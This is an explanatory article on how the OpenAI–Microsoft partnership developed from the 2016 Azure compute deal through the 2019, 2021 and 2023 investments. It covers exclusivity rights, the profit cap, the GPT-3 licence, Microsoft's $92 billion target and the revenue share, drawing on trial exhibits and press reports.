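# The OpenAI–Microsoft partnership from 2019 to the end of exclusivity in April 2026

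## The two companies before 2019 and the rights they would trade

OpenAI is an American artificial intelligence company, best known for the chatbot ChatGPT. Microsoft makes software such as Windows and Office, and its Azure business rents out computing power and software over the internet. In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and became its exclusive cloud provider and main licensee. Later contracts expanded Microsoft's rights, and a series of amendments starting in January 2025 removed them. On 27 April 2026 Microsoft's licence became non-exclusive, and OpenAI gained the right to sell all its products on any company's cloud.

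The two companies had done business on much looser terms for almost three years before the 2019 investment. OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory, with Sam Altman, a start-up investor, and Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, as co-chairs. In its founding statement, OpenAI (2015) promised to work for the benefit of humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", to encourage its researchers to publish, and to share any patents with the world. It also announced that its donors had committed $1 billion, but it received far less. OpenAI later reported receiving less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

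One of the founding donors was Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business and Azure's main competitor. This surprised Microsoft. "AWS seems to have sneaked in there," its chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote to his team within hours of the announcement, according to the Seattle technology news site GeekWire. Microsoft was far behind Amazon in the cloud market. The research firm Gartner (2017) estimated that in 2015 Amazon had 39.8% of the world market for rented computing infrastructure and Microsoft had 5.8%. Microsoft was growing faster, but by 2018 it still had only 15.5% to Amazon's 47.8%, according to Gartner.

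Nadella's message, like many internal documents from these years, became public as an exhibit in Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. Musk's side selected the exhibits to support his case, and OpenAI selected the emails it has published to rebut him, so both sets are partial records.

### What "exclusive" covered

Accounts of the later partnership often call it "exclusive" and leave it there. The word covered three separate rights:

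- Compute exclusivity: OpenAI's duty to buy its computing power, or "compute", only from Microsoft. Compute here means the power needed both to train AI models and to run them for users. A weaker version is the right of first refusal, which let Microsoft supply new capacity before OpenAI could buy it from a rival.
- Exclusive licence: Microsoft's right to use and sell OpenAI's technology, which OpenAI could not grant to other firms. With a licence, Microsoft can build OpenAI's models into its own products and charge for them.
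- API exclusivity: the rule that OpenAI's API could be offered on no cloud but Azure. An API is the interface through which other firms' software calls OpenAI's models, and those firms usually pay by use. Under this rule, a bank that bought all its cloud services from Amazon could not add OpenAI's models to its Amazon account.

Money also passed between the companies in ways that do not depend on exclusivity. A revenue share pays one company a fixed percentage of the other's sales, and it can continue even if the recipient has lost every exclusive right. A shareholder gains when a company becomes more valuable, no matter where that company buys its computing or who else sells its products.

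A company could give up one right and keep others, as Microsoft did in the agreement of October 2025. It gave up its right of first refusal over OpenAI's new computing purchases, GeekWire reports, but kept its rights to OpenAI's technology until 2032 and ended up with about 27% of the shares. From then on, OpenAI could train a model in an Amazon data centre without first offering the work to Microsoft. Amazon would earn the rent on the machines, but Microsoft could still use the model in its own software, and its OpenAI shares would still gain value if the model sold well.

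In 2016 Microsoft had none of these rights. OpenAI was a customer with a steep discount, and its need for computing was about to grow very quickly.

### Why computing power became OpenAI's main cost

Training a model means running a neural network on large amounts of data, or through many practice matches if it is learning a game, and adjusting the network's internal numbers a little each time. The arithmetic is simple, but there is an enormous amount of it. Graphics processing units (GPUs) are suited to this work because they carry out many calculations at once. A bigger network or a longer training run needs more GPUs.

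OpenAI's research director, Ilya Sutskever, did not at first think this was the main obstacle. In February 2016 he told Musk that large clusters of machines were worth having but mattered less than ideas, and that ideas came from good people. By June 2017 he had changed his mind, and he explained why in emails published by OpenAI (2024). In the past, a big cluster let a laboratory run many small experiments side by side, which was not much of an advantage, and a university could still compete with Google. Then researchers learned to make hundreds of GPUs work on a single experiment. A laboratory could now run an experiment 100 times bigger than one machine could manage, in about the same time. Sutskever attributed 95% of progress to running big experiments quickly, and he estimated that the smallest cluster a laboratory needed to compete had grown 10 to 100 times.

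A month later he added that breakthroughs had historically come from models that took seven to ten days to train. When experiments ran longer, he wrote, researchers struggled to keep everything in their heads and improve the work step by step, and when they ran shorter, researchers used a bigger model. Hardware therefore limited which breakthroughs were possible. He wanted OpenAI to go from 600 GPUs to 5,000 as soon as possible, which would cost up to $12 million for equipment and $5 million to $6 million to run for a year. He expected hardware spending to rise exponentially every year after that. He guessed that reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's charter defines as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, would take less than $10 billion in hardware.

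OpenAI's tax filings support his account, at least on the direction of spending. ProPublica's *Openai Inc* puts total expenses at $11.2 million in 2016, $28.7 million in 2017 and $51.5 million in 2018. The 2018 filing, reproduced in Siviq's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*, lists $30.6 million for cloud computing, or 59% of the total, and $15.4 million for staff. In 2017, OpenAI had spent $15.8 million on staff and $7.9 million on cloud computing, so computing accounted for almost all of the increase in spending between the two years.

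### From Amazon to Azure, 2016

OpenAI ran its early research on Amazon Web Services (AWS). According to an August 2016 Microsoft slide deck, AWS was providing $50 million of computing in return for $10 million in committed funds, and the contract was due for renewal that September. Microsoft saw the renewal as an opportunity, and Nadella approached Altman.

In late August Altman wrote to Musk that he had negotiated a $50 million "compute donation" from Microsoft over three years, and asked whether Musk objected to leaving Amazon. Altman disliked Amazon's terms, especially the marketing commitments it wanted, and did not think much of its technology. Musk slightly preferred Microsoft, mainly because he preferred Nadella to Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos.

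Microsoft also wanted marketing. *OpenAI email archives*, a compilation of the court emails on the forum LessWrong, includes the non-binding term sheet that Altman forwarded on 16 September. It proposed that OpenAI test several Microsoft products, give feedback on them, and "evangelize" them and Azure to other researchers and developers. Musk replied that the proposal made him feel nauseous. Altman answered that he had felt the same and that Microsoft had already agreed to drop the clause. Four days later Musk's chief of staff, Sam Teller, reported that the new terms required no evangelizing, called for a good-faith effort at OpenAI's sole discretion, and let either side end the agreement at any time.

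Reports of this deal give its value as either $60 million or $50 million. The $60 million is the list price of the computing that OpenAI would receive over three years. OpenAI would pay $10 million for it, so the discount was worth $50 million, which is evidently what Altman meant by a donation. Teller's message referred to an agreement "for a full $50m", and an earlier GeekWire article took this to mean that OpenAI would pay Microsoft $50 million. That reading is almost certainly wrong, since a year later Microsoft managers described the 2016 deal as $10 million for $60 million of Azure services.

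Those managers also projected that Microsoft would lose $15 million on the deal over the three years, according to emails quoted in PC Gamer's *Microsoft might be all-in on OpenAI now*. OpenAI paid $0.24 for an hour of GPU time with a list price of $1.15. The projected loss was much smaller than the discount because list prices include a wide margin over what the machines cost to run.

Microsoft expected publicity in exchange. The August slide deck described OpenAI as a way to win a well-known customer from Amazon, gain a "halo effect" for Azure's new GPU service, and attract developers new to Azure. When the companies announced the deal in November, *OpenAI and Microsoft* (Brockman, Sutskever and Altman, 2016) called Azure OpenAI's "primary" cloud platform, and Microsoft used the same word. OpenAI would run most of its large experiments on Azure, but the deal was not exclusive and it could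 run others elsewhere. OpenAI also promised to share its results with everyone, so Microsoft would learn no more from the published papers than Google or Amazon could.

### The Dota 2 request, 2017

The arrangement came under strain within a year over OpenAI's plan to train a system that could beat the best human players at Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five fight for control of a map. In June 2017 Musk called Nadella to ask for 10,000 servers with the latest Nvidia GPUs, and came away thinking that Microsoft would probably agree.

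On 11 August OpenAI's system beat a professional in the simpler one-against-one version of the game. Nadella sent congratulations, and Altman used the occasion to propose a partnership on the full five-against-five game, which he thought would need about $300 million of computing at Azure's list prices. He wrote that OpenAI could pay for some of this, but not much. The request was five times the list value of the 2016 deal and about six times what OpenAI would take in during 2018.

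Nadella passed the question to his cloud executives, who had just learned that OpenAI was on course to use up its three-year allowance in half the time. Jason Zander, who ran Azure, thought that the names of Altman and Musk would help to sell Azure, and he was willing to treat a modest loss as a marketing expense. But his team calculated that the new deal would cost Microsoft about $150 million more than the existing contract, and he told Nadella that this made it a "non-starter". In an email quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft feared that OpenAI might jump to Amazon and badmouth Azure*, he wrote that the deal would be worthwhile only if it brought in more than $500 million of extra revenue that Microsoft could not get more efficiently some other way. Sponsoring a game-playing project was unlikely to bring in that much, which was about a sixth of Microsoft's entire 2017 revenue from rented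 infrastructure, estimated by Gartner at $3.1 billion.

Microsoft's marketing staff were also uneasy about the subject, because they had understood from Nadella that the company did not want to promote "machines beating humans". Zander thought they were taking this too literally. Cost decided the matter, and the emails give no sign that this concern did.

Altman then proposed a partnership with Xbox, Microsoft's games business, in which OpenAI would share its technology and intellectual property in return for more support for the Dota research. The Xbox team was interested, but not enough to cover the further $35 million to $50 million in Azure credits that OpenAI wanted. The proposal was an early version of the 2019 deal, in which Microsoft supplied computing in return for rights to OpenAI's technology, but in 2017 nobody at Microsoft thought the technology was worth the price.

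OpenAI took the Dota project to Google instead, which its agreement with Microsoft did not prevent. The 2016 contract had called for only $10 million in total, so OpenAI probably bought most of its $30.6 million of cloud computing in 2018 on other terms, from Google or Microsoft.

### Doubts at Microsoft in early 2018

By January 2018 Brett Tanzer, the Azure manager who dealt with OpenAI, had told Altman he was struggling to find anyone at Microsoft to sponsor a larger deal. Nadella raised the question with his senior staff again. Nadella wrote that Musk was telling people OpenAI was close to a big advance towards AGI. He also wrote that OpenAI was working at a level no other group inside or outside Microsoft had reached, yet Microsoft was only renting out hardware at a discount and getting nothing back to help its own work. "I can't tell what research they are doing," he added, as quoted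 in TechCentral.ie's *Nadella to testify on role in OpenAI’s founding* (2026).

Most of the replies were sceptical. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, doubted that any AGI breakthrough was near and could not see what Microsoft would get for more money. He complained that OpenAI was treating Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs". Harry Shum, who led AI research, had visited the laboratory a year earlier and had seen no sign of an immediate breakthrough. Eric Horvitz, another senior researcher, had tried to interest OpenAI in systems that help people think rather than systems that defeat them. The conversation was friendly, but he did not expect it to lead anywhere.

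The discussion continued because OpenAI might go to Amazon. Tanzer had noticed that OpenAI's people had recently been "across the lake" in Seattle, where Amazon has its headquarters. Scott worried that OpenAI would "storm off to Amazon in a huff" and publicly criticize Azure. He took the risk seriously because OpenAI was recruiting well and gaining influence among researchers, though he was not sure that its goodwill was worth what it was asking.

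Zander feared more than bad publicity. PC Gamer reports that in his worst case, OpenAI would leave for AWS, criticise Microsoft on the way, and then produce a major innovation that it shared with Microsoft's competitor. He argued that Microsoft should walk away only if it was convinced that OpenAI would never create intellectual property that gave its cloud partner a unique advantage. This was a better argument than the one about reputation, because Microsoft could not know what OpenAI would invent, and a discount on GPU time gave it no claim on the result.

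Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. By March, Microsoft's executives had heard that OpenAI planned a commercial arm. Scott wrote in an email that he wondered whether the large donors knew, and that he could not imagine they had funded an open research effort so that it could become a closed business. The plan led in 2019 to a "capped-profit" company, which put a fixed limit on investors' returns. This company could offer Microsoft a share of the profits and technology rights that Microsoft's competitors would not have, neither of which the 2016 contract had included.

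## The first investment and the GPT-3 licence, 2019 to 2022

By early 2019 OpenAI needed far more money than its donors had given. It expected to spend billions of dollars over the following years on cloud computing, staff and supercomputers, but as a nonprofit it could not raise the money by selling shares. In March 2019 it set up a capped-profit company, OpenAI LP, under the nonprofit and moved most of its staff there (OpenAI, 2019).

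### How the profit cap worked

OpenAI LP was a limited partnership, in which a general partner runs the business and limited partners contribute money or work in return for a claim on the profits. OpenAI's nonprofit was the general partner, so its board kept control. Investors and employees were limited partners. They all signed agreements, with a warning in a big purple box at the front, accepting that OpenAI's charter came first even if they lost some or all of their stake.

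Each investor agreed with OpenAI in advance on a cap on its returns, set as a multiple of its investment. If OpenAI LP made a profit and the board approved a payout, the investor would receive its share until its total payouts reached the cap. Anything above that would go to the nonprofit. Only directors without a financial stake could vote on payouts, and OpenAI gave no date for any payout. It hoped to build safe AGI first and then work out how to produce a return.

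The first investors included Khosla Ventures, a venture capital firm, and the charitable foundation of Reid Hoffman, who co-founded LinkedIn and sat on Microsoft's board. Their returns were capped at 100 times their investment. In TechCrunch's example, an investor who put in $10 million would reach the cap after earning $1 billion. OpenAI expected to offer lower caps in later rounds, and it negotiated them with each investor. The 100-times cap therefore applied only to the first round, a point often missed, as the forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* explains.

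Microsoft was not part of that round, and OpenAI declined to disclose Microsoft's cap, as Kahn (2019) reported in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*. Later reports put the maximum return on Microsoft's first $1 billion at $20 billion, or 20 times the investment. Under that cap, if Microsoft's stake had earned $5 billion, Microsoft would have kept all of it. If the stake had earned $50 billion, Microsoft would have kept $20 billion and the nonprofit would have received the other $30 billion. With a cap of 100 times, Microsoft would have kept the whole $50 billion. The cap did not guarantee a return, so Microsoft could have lost its money if OpenAI had never made a profit.

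Neither company announced the $20 billion figure, but it is consistent with a projection that came out in 2026 at the trial of Musk's lawsuit. In a January 2023 memo to the board, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, projected that Microsoft would receive $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion, GeekWire reports. If $20 billion of that came from the first $1 billion, the other $12 billion would return $72 billion, exactly six times the investment. According to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, Altman had said in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits" by then. Other splits would also add up to $92 billion, but 20 times on the first investment and six times on the later ones is plausible.

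OpenAI defended such high limits by arguing that AGI would be worth many times more, so most of the value would still reach the nonprofit. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, wrote to Nadella, Scott and others on 14 July 2019 that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies, presumably meaning their market values. She was "not sure it is terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". A cap directs money to the nonprofit only if profits exceed it, and few companies ever become worth that much.

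Hood also thought the cap mattered little to Microsoft. According to the emails that GeekWire found in the court filings, she expected Microsoft to earn far more from Azure than from its capped return if OpenAI succeeded. OpenAI would pay Microsoft for computing, and the cap did not apply to those payments.

### The deal of July 2019

On 22 July 2019, eight days after Hood's email, the companies announced that Microsoft would invest $1 billion in OpenAI. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chairman and chief technology officer, said on the forum Hacker News that it was a cash investment, in reply to people who guessed that much of it would arrive as Azure services, like the discounted computing of 2016 (SiliconANGLE, 2019). The difference was smaller than it looked, because OpenAI would spend some of the cash on Azure.

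Microsoft also obtained an option to invest a second $1 billion, which neither company mentioned in its announcement. GeekWire reported the option years later from the court filings.

OpenAI (2019) wrote that Microsoft would "become our exclusive cloud provider". Microsoft (2019) used the phrase "exclusive computing partnership" in the headline of the joint press release and added that OpenAI would move its services to Azure. OpenAI could no longer choose another cloud provider, as it had when it took the Dota 2 project to Google. The two companies would also develop new supercomputing technology together within Azure.

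Compute exclusivity dates from July 2019. Some later reports place it in January 2023, probably because Microsoft (2023) used "Exclusive cloud provider" as a heading when it announced a much larger investment. But the sentence under that heading begins "As OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider", which describes a position Microsoft already held. The 2023 announcement added a list of what Azure would run, covering all of OpenAI's research, products and API services. OpenAI had no API in July 2019. Kahn added to the confusion in the week of the 2019 deal by writing that Azure would be OpenAI's "preferred" platform, a word the companies had used about commercial rights.

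The companies were vaguer about licensing rights. OpenAI intended to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its "preferred partner" for selling them. The restriction to pre-AGI technologies became important in later contracts. OpenAI presented licensing as a way to pay for computing without shifting its focus to building a product. Brockman told Kahn that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any technology, and that it would refuse if a licence conflicted with its mission. According to GeekWire, Microsoft received a commercial licence in the 2019 deal, but the companies did not say which models it covered or call it exclusive.

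### Why Microsoft changed its mind

Eighteen months earlier, Microsoft's executives saw little reason to give OpenAI more computing power, and Scott was among the most doubtful. In 2026 he testified that his March 2018 email about OpenAI's donors referred to his friend Hoffman. Later in 2018, over dinner with Altman and a retired Microsoft executive, Scott learned that Hoffman was investing in the new company and joining the nonprofit's board. Altman was also raising $500 million and leaving Y Combinator, the start-up investor he ran, to lead OpenAI full time, according to GeekWire's report of the testimony.

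Scott had a stake in this account, because Musk's lawyers were using his 2018 email as evidence that Microsoft knew OpenAI was abandoning its mission. Microsoft invested because it feared falling behind Google, and Hoffman's support only removed an objection.

Scott explained that fear to Nadella and Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, in an email exchange on 12 June 2019. The exchange, Nadella and Scott's *Thoughts on OpenAI* (2019), later became a court exhibit. Scott had been "highly dismissive" of OpenAI and Google's laboratories while they were competing to win at games, which he now called a mistake. The laboratories had since used the same infrastructure for language models, and Microsoft could not easily copy the results.

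His example was BERT, a language model developed by Google. Microsoft had the design, but took about six months to train its own copy of the large version, which had 340 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), because its infrastructure was inadequate. Google had already had BERT for at least six months when Microsoft started, so it had about a year to put the model into products and move on to larger ones. Scott noted that Google Search had just improved by 10 percentage points on one measure of question answering that Microsoft tracked, and that Gmail's sentence completion was getting "scarily good". He thought Microsoft was "multiple years behind the competition" in the scale of its machine learning.

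Nadella replied the same day, copying in Hood, that the email explained "why I want us to do this".

Gates disagreed. Nadella testified that Gates wanted Microsoft to "just do our own", spending the money on its own laboratory to catch up in AI. According to Fortune, Nadella has also recalled Gates telling him, "you're going to burn this billion dollars". Some outsiders were puzzled by the investment too. Ben Recht, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, pointed out to Kahn that Microsoft already had one of the most respected private research institutions in the world.

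Scott answered that Microsoft's researchers were good but too few of them worked on deep learning, the training of large neural networks. He wrote in the June email that even with more resources, they would need time to learn to work at a larger scale. He and Hood then asked Microsoft's board to approve the $1 billion. In an appendix to their memo, quoted by GeekWire, Scott warned that "gaps in experience and talent" would make an in-house programme "time-consuming and risky".

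Scott also argued that Azure needed a "frontier AI workload", meaning a customer whose demands would show Microsoft's engineers what they had to build. Google had this advantage over Microsoft. OpenAI's demand for GPUs, which had annoyed Scott in 2018, was now part of his case for investing.

Nadella and Scott also thought OpenAI's research was more promising than the other approaches of the time. OpenAI was working on large language models built from transformers, the type of neural network used in BERT. The board approved the investment. According to GeekWire, Nadella acknowledged at the trial that Microsoft could not build two supercomputers, so it had to divert scarce computing from its own AI teams, and that it was "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI". Gates's plan would have avoided that dependency but would have caused the delay that Scott feared.

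### The veto over "Major Decisions"

Microsoft also gained a say in OpenAI's "Major Decisions", a right that neither company announced. The partnership agreement required the limited partners' approval for these decisions, which included changes to the company's structure, payments to partners, and any merger or dissolution. OpenAI described the right in an internal memo of June 2019, which GeekWire found among the court filings.

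Approval required a majority, and the agreement weighted the partners' votes by how much money they had contributed. Microsoft had contributed 85% of the total, so the other partners could not reach a majority without it.

If the 85% includes the whole $1 billion, the other partners had put in about $176 million. They would have needed to contribute more than $1 billion to outvote Microsoft. Even if OpenAI had raised the full $500 million Altman was seeking in 2018, Microsoft would still have had two-thirds of the votes. Its share later grew, and Michael Wetter, who works on corporate development at Microsoft, testified that at one point the company had contributed 98% of the capital.

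The nonprofit's board still controlled OpenAI. Microsoft could veto a merger or a restructuring but could not impose one. It held the veto as a limited partner and did not need a board seat to use it. Brockman told Kahn that Microsoft was also entitled to a seat but had not taken it up.

Wetter testified that Microsoft had never rejected a request for approval, GeekWire reports. This is weaker evidence of Microsoft's restraint than it sounds, because a company that needs a partner's consent will usually negotiate before it asks. OpenAI had to negotiate in 2025, when it wanted to abandon the capped-profit structure.

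### The exclusive licence to GPT-3

Scott testified that the companies had built their first AI supercomputer within six months of the 2019 deal, and that OpenAI used it to train GPT-3. This language model had 175 billion parameters, more than 500 times as many as the version of BERT that Microsoft had struggled to copy. Users could give it almost any task in written English, and it would reply in text. In June 2020 OpenAI began to offer GPT-3 through an API, its first commercial product, and tens of thousands of people and companies applied for access.

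On 22 September 2020 Microsoft (2020) announced that it would "exclusively license" GPT-3. OpenAI (2020) left out the word "exclusively" and wrote that it had licensed the model to Microsoft "for their own products and services". Both companies said OpenAI would keep selling access through its API, so other firms could still use GPT-3.

Those firms did not get the model itself, and they could customize it only with the tools OpenAI provided. Only Microsoft could "access and repurpose GPT-3's underlying code", according to Legal IT Insider's *Microsoft to accelerate AI solutions for customers after exclusively licensing OpenAI’s GPT-3*. Google or Amazon could at most become an API customer. Legal IT Insider also noted questions about how far the exclusivity went, and the two announcements did little to settle them.

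Microsoft began using its rights in 2021. It added GPT-3 to Power Apps, a tool for people who cannot program, to turn plain-English requests into formulas. GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary, worked with OpenAI on Copilot, which suggests code as programmers type. Copilot used Codex, a model based on GPT-3.

Musk objected on Twitter that the licence seemed like "the opposite of open" and that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". The first complaint was hard to answer, because OpenAI had promised in 2015 to share its patents with the world and was now giving one company access to a model that it withheld from everyone else. The licence alone did not support the second complaint, since OpenAI still ran its own API and chose its own customers. But Microsoft was also OpenAI's only cloud provider and could block a merger or a restructuring, so Musk had a stronger case than the public announcements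 suggested.

In October 2020 Microsoft's executives discussed the perception that they were "effectively owning" OpenAI, and Nadella told them to give Musk's criticism some thought, according to meeting notes cited in a court order. GeekWire reports that Nadella testified Musk had never contacted him to object to the 2019 deal or the GPT-3 licence, although each had the other's phone number.

### The 2021 investment and the Azure OpenAI Service

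In February 2021, while the companies were negotiating a new investment, Altman wrote to Microsoft's team that OpenAI was "happy to move significantly from the term sheet" and that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can". They completed the deal in March for up to $2 billion, twice the amount of Microsoft's 2019 option. It is unclear whether Microsoft exercised that option or negotiated separately.

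The companies kept the 2021 investment private for almost two years. Microsoft acknowledged it in January 2023, when it mentioned "our previous investments in 2019 and 2021" in passing and gave no amount. Quartz, reporting on the 2026 trial, lists it as $2 billion. Until 2023, the public record therefore showed that Microsoft had committed $1 billion to OpenAI, when the true figure was up to $3 billion.

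Later in 2021 Microsoft began to sell access to OpenAI's models itself. At its Ignite conference it introduced the Azure OpenAI Service, which let businesses call GPT-3 through Azure. Microsoft's *New Azure OpenAI Service combines access to powerful GPT-3 language models* explains that OpenAI's own API had not met some potential customers' needs for tighter security, control over which employees had access, private network connections, data protection, or more capacity. Microsoft also supplied filters for requests and responses and monitored customers for misuse. At first it admitted only invited customers with a well-defined use in mind.

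A bank could now buy access to GPT-3 from either OpenAI or Microsoft. Microsoft supplied the computing in both cases, because the model ran on Azure. If the bank chose the Azure OpenAI Service, Microsoft also had the customer relationship and could sell the bank other cloud services. OpenAI gained a large sales channel, but its main investor now competed with it to sell its models.

OpenAI said in March 2019 that it would focus on developing new technology, "not commercial products". By 2022, the goal people inside the company cited most often was $100 million in revenue, according to notes kept by Mira Murati, then its vice president of applied AI and partnerships. Altman had told employees that Nadella and Scott said OpenAI had to reach that figure to justify Microsoft's next investment, which could be as much as $10 billion. GeekWire reports that OpenAI responded by hiring more salespeople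 and building up its business with large companies.

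## The 2023 investment contract and its AGI clause

In April 2022, as Nadella prepared to put another $10 billion into OpenAI, he wrote in an internal email that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become ‘the next IBM’* explains that IBM built its personal computer in the 1980s but got the operating system from Microsoft, then a small supplier. The operating system proved to be the more valuable part. Nadella feared that OpenAI would similarly own the models customers wanted, while Microsoft would own the machines they ran on.

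Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, presented the email at the 2026 trial. GeekWire reports that Nadella testified that the decision to invest was a "one-way door" because Microsoft could not build a second supercomputer for itself. Microsoft was also outsourcing much of its core development, so Nadella wanted it to have access to whatever the partnership produced and to keep building its own expertise, and both aims shaped the contract.

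Before investing again, Microsoft also wanted proof that OpenAI could sell something. The $100 million revenue target tested whether OpenAI would behave like a business. It was only 1% of the proposed investment, too little to have been meant to show that Microsoft would soon earn its money back. Microsoft had applied similar pressure before. Heath (2026), in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, quotes a filing by Musk's lawyers saying that Microsoft's board first approved $2 billion for the 2019 deal, then held the investment to $1 billion in the hope that a smaller sum would "press OpenAI to commercialize".

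Negotiations began in the summer of 2022. On 24 August Gates, who had been sceptical of this approach to AI, hosted a dinner at his home near Seattle. There Altman secretly demonstrated a chatbot running on GPT-4, the successor to the GPT-3 models, to Microsoft's senior researchers. This account comes from the draft of a book that Nadella was co-writing, another of the trial exhibits that Heath describes.

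OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, using an older model, and it reached 100 million users within two months. In mid-January 2023 Nadella texted Altman to ask when OpenAI would start charging for it, and said sooner was best. Two weeks later Altman told him that ChatGPT had 6 million daily users, which was all OpenAI could serve, and that it had turned away 50 million people who tried to sign up, according to messages GeekWire found in the court filings. The paid version went on sale on 1 February at $20 a month. At that price, about 417,000 subscribers, or 7% of daily users, would bring in $100 million a year. The revenue target no longer mattered much, but OpenAI's need for computing power had grown.

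### The terms of January 2023

On 23 January 2023 the companies announced a "multiyear, multibillion dollar investment". *Microsoft Strengthens OpenAI Partnership with Further Investment* (Paoli, 2023) noted at the time that they gave no figure. The $10 billion figure came from the press. Two weeks earlier, *Microsoft is weighing $10 billion investment in OpenAI, sources say* (Mathews and Kahn, 2023) had reported that Microsoft planned to invest up to that amount. Evidence at the 2026 trial confirmed the figure, which brought the total to $13 billion when added to the earlier investments of $1 billion and $2 billion.

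Most of the contract stayed private until Musk's lawsuit. The filing that Heath quotes sets out how Microsoft's rights grew from one deal to the next:

| | 2019 | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $1 billion | $2 billion | $10 billion |
| Cap on return | 20 times | 6 times | 6 times at first |
| Maximum return | $20 billion | $12 billion | $60 billion at first |
| Technology licensed | One model | Any model developed during the contract, except AGI | All intellectual property developed before or during the contract, except AGI |
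| Microsoft staff working inside OpenAI | Not stated | Up to 10 | Up to 20 |

Musk's lawyers wrote the filing to make Microsoft look greedy, so its commentary is less reliable than its figures, which agree with Microsoft's memo to its board.

The 2023 licence was much broader than the 2021 one. It covered OpenAI's intellectual property, which includes the methods and software behind a model as well as the model itself. Microsoft would need those methods and software to build a similar model. Microsoft also held the exclusive right to commercialize this property, according to *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026).

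The right to place engineers inside OpenAI served the same purpose. Nadella acknowledged in court that with 20 people there, one in ten of OpenAI's engineers would be a Microsoft employee. Staff at the FTC, the US competition and consumer protection agency, noted in a January 2025 report on AI partnerships that such arrangements let companies share knowledge of technology and intellectual property. This was a sensible answer to Nadella's fear about IBM, because if OpenAI did become the next Microsoft, Microsoft would have a licence to its technology and some employees who knew how it worked.

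### The $92 billion target

The contract gave each investor a "target redemption amount", the total return it was to receive under the capped-profit structure. Microsoft's was $92 billion, the figure in Brad Smith's January 2023 memo to the board. This equals the sum of the maximum returns on the three investments.

The $92 billion "target" was a ceiling, not a forecast or a promise, and Microsoft would get only a share of any profits that OpenAI's board paid out. M.G. Siegler, who writes the technology newsletter Spyglass, describes that share as 75% until Microsoft had recovered its investment and 49% afterwards. On those terms OpenAI, which had never made an annual profit, would have had to pay out about $17 billion in profits for Microsoft to get its $13 billion back, and a further $161 billion for Microsoft to reach $92 billion.

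According to a footnote in the memo, the ceiling would also rise by 20% a year from 2025 until Microsoft had received the full amount. The target also rose with inflation, but the figures below leave that out. They assume that OpenAI paid nothing in the meantime and that the first increase took effect in 2025.

| Year | Increase | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first increase | | $92.0 billion |
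| 2025 | $18.4 billion | $110.4 billion |
| 2026 | $22.1 billion | $132.5 billion |
| 2027 | $26.5 billion | $159.0 billion |
| 2028 | $31.8 billion | $190.8 billion |

Each increase is larger than the last because it applies to the previous year's total. The target doubles when 1.2ⁿ = 2, where n is the number of years, which gives n = ln 2 ÷ ln 1.2, or about 3.8 years. If the increase comes only once a year, the target passes $184 billion at the fourth increase.

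In court, Molo described these terms as "not bad." Nadella answered that Molo should write "92," "zero" or "negative," because Microsoft could have lost everything. He added that Microsoft had spent a lot beyond the $13 billion to supply the computing. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) quotes Nadella as saying the investments "worked out well because we took the risk."

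He was right that the memo guaranteed nothing. Risk justifies a high cap, but it is less obvious why the cap should keep growing. The best explanation is that the annual increase compensated Microsoft for waiting. *Non-profit motives*, an article on OpenAI's structure, notes that the company could reinvest all its profits until it achieved AGI. Under a fixed cap, Microsoft might have waited 15 years for the same $92 billion it could have received in five. Still, 20% a year is a steep rate, and after ten increases the $92 billion would have grown to about $570 billion.

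Every increase came at the nonprofit's expense, because it raised the amount that investors could take before the rest went to the nonprofit. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, told the court that OpenAI would have had to make $275 billion to pay every target in full. The nonprofit's own target was $6.08 billion, about 2% of the total, in return for intellectual property valued at $60.8 million. Microsoft's target was 15 times as large, and Schizer asked whether its contribution was also worth 15 times the nonprofit's.

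His comparison leaves out the nonprofit's claim on everything above the targets, which had no limit and was supposed to be the point of capping profits. But the annual increases weakened that claim too. *Non-profit motives* says that the 20% rise also applied to the first investors' 100-times cap. If every target had grown at that rate, the nonprofit's claim would have started at $570 billion after four years, up from $275 billion. OpenAI would have had to become one of the most profitable companies in history before the cap gave the nonprofit more than its small fixed share.

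None of these sums ever fell due, because OpenAI exchanged the capped claims for ordinary shares in October 2025.

### The revenue share

OpenAI had no profits to count toward the target, but it did have sales, on which the revenue share was based. The companies agreed in 2021 to share revenue and, according to the filing by Musk's lawyers, settled on an 80–20 split in 2023. Each company paid the other 20% of its revenue from certain sales, so whichever company made the sale kept 80%.

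Suppose a customer spends $100 on ChatGPT. OpenAI sends $20 to Microsoft and keeps $80. It has to pay for computing out of that $80, and in 2023 all of its computing payments went to Microsoft as well.

Suppose a bank spends $100 on OpenAI's models through the Azure OpenAI Service. Microsoft collects the $100, sends $20 to OpenAI and keeps $80. Microsoft owns the machines, so it bears the cost of running the model.

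Before costs, each company earned four times as much from its own sale as from its partner's, so each had a good reason to try to win the customer first.

The evidence for the 20% rate is good. The filing gives the 80–20 split, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* cites the technology news site The Information for the 20% that Microsoft paid on its Azure sales of OpenAI models. OpenAI and Microsoft have confirmed the arrangement without stating the rate. In a joint statement in February 2026, they said the arrangement had always covered revenue from OpenAI's partnerships with other cloud providers. OpenAI therefore could not avoid the payments by selling through a Microsoft competitor.

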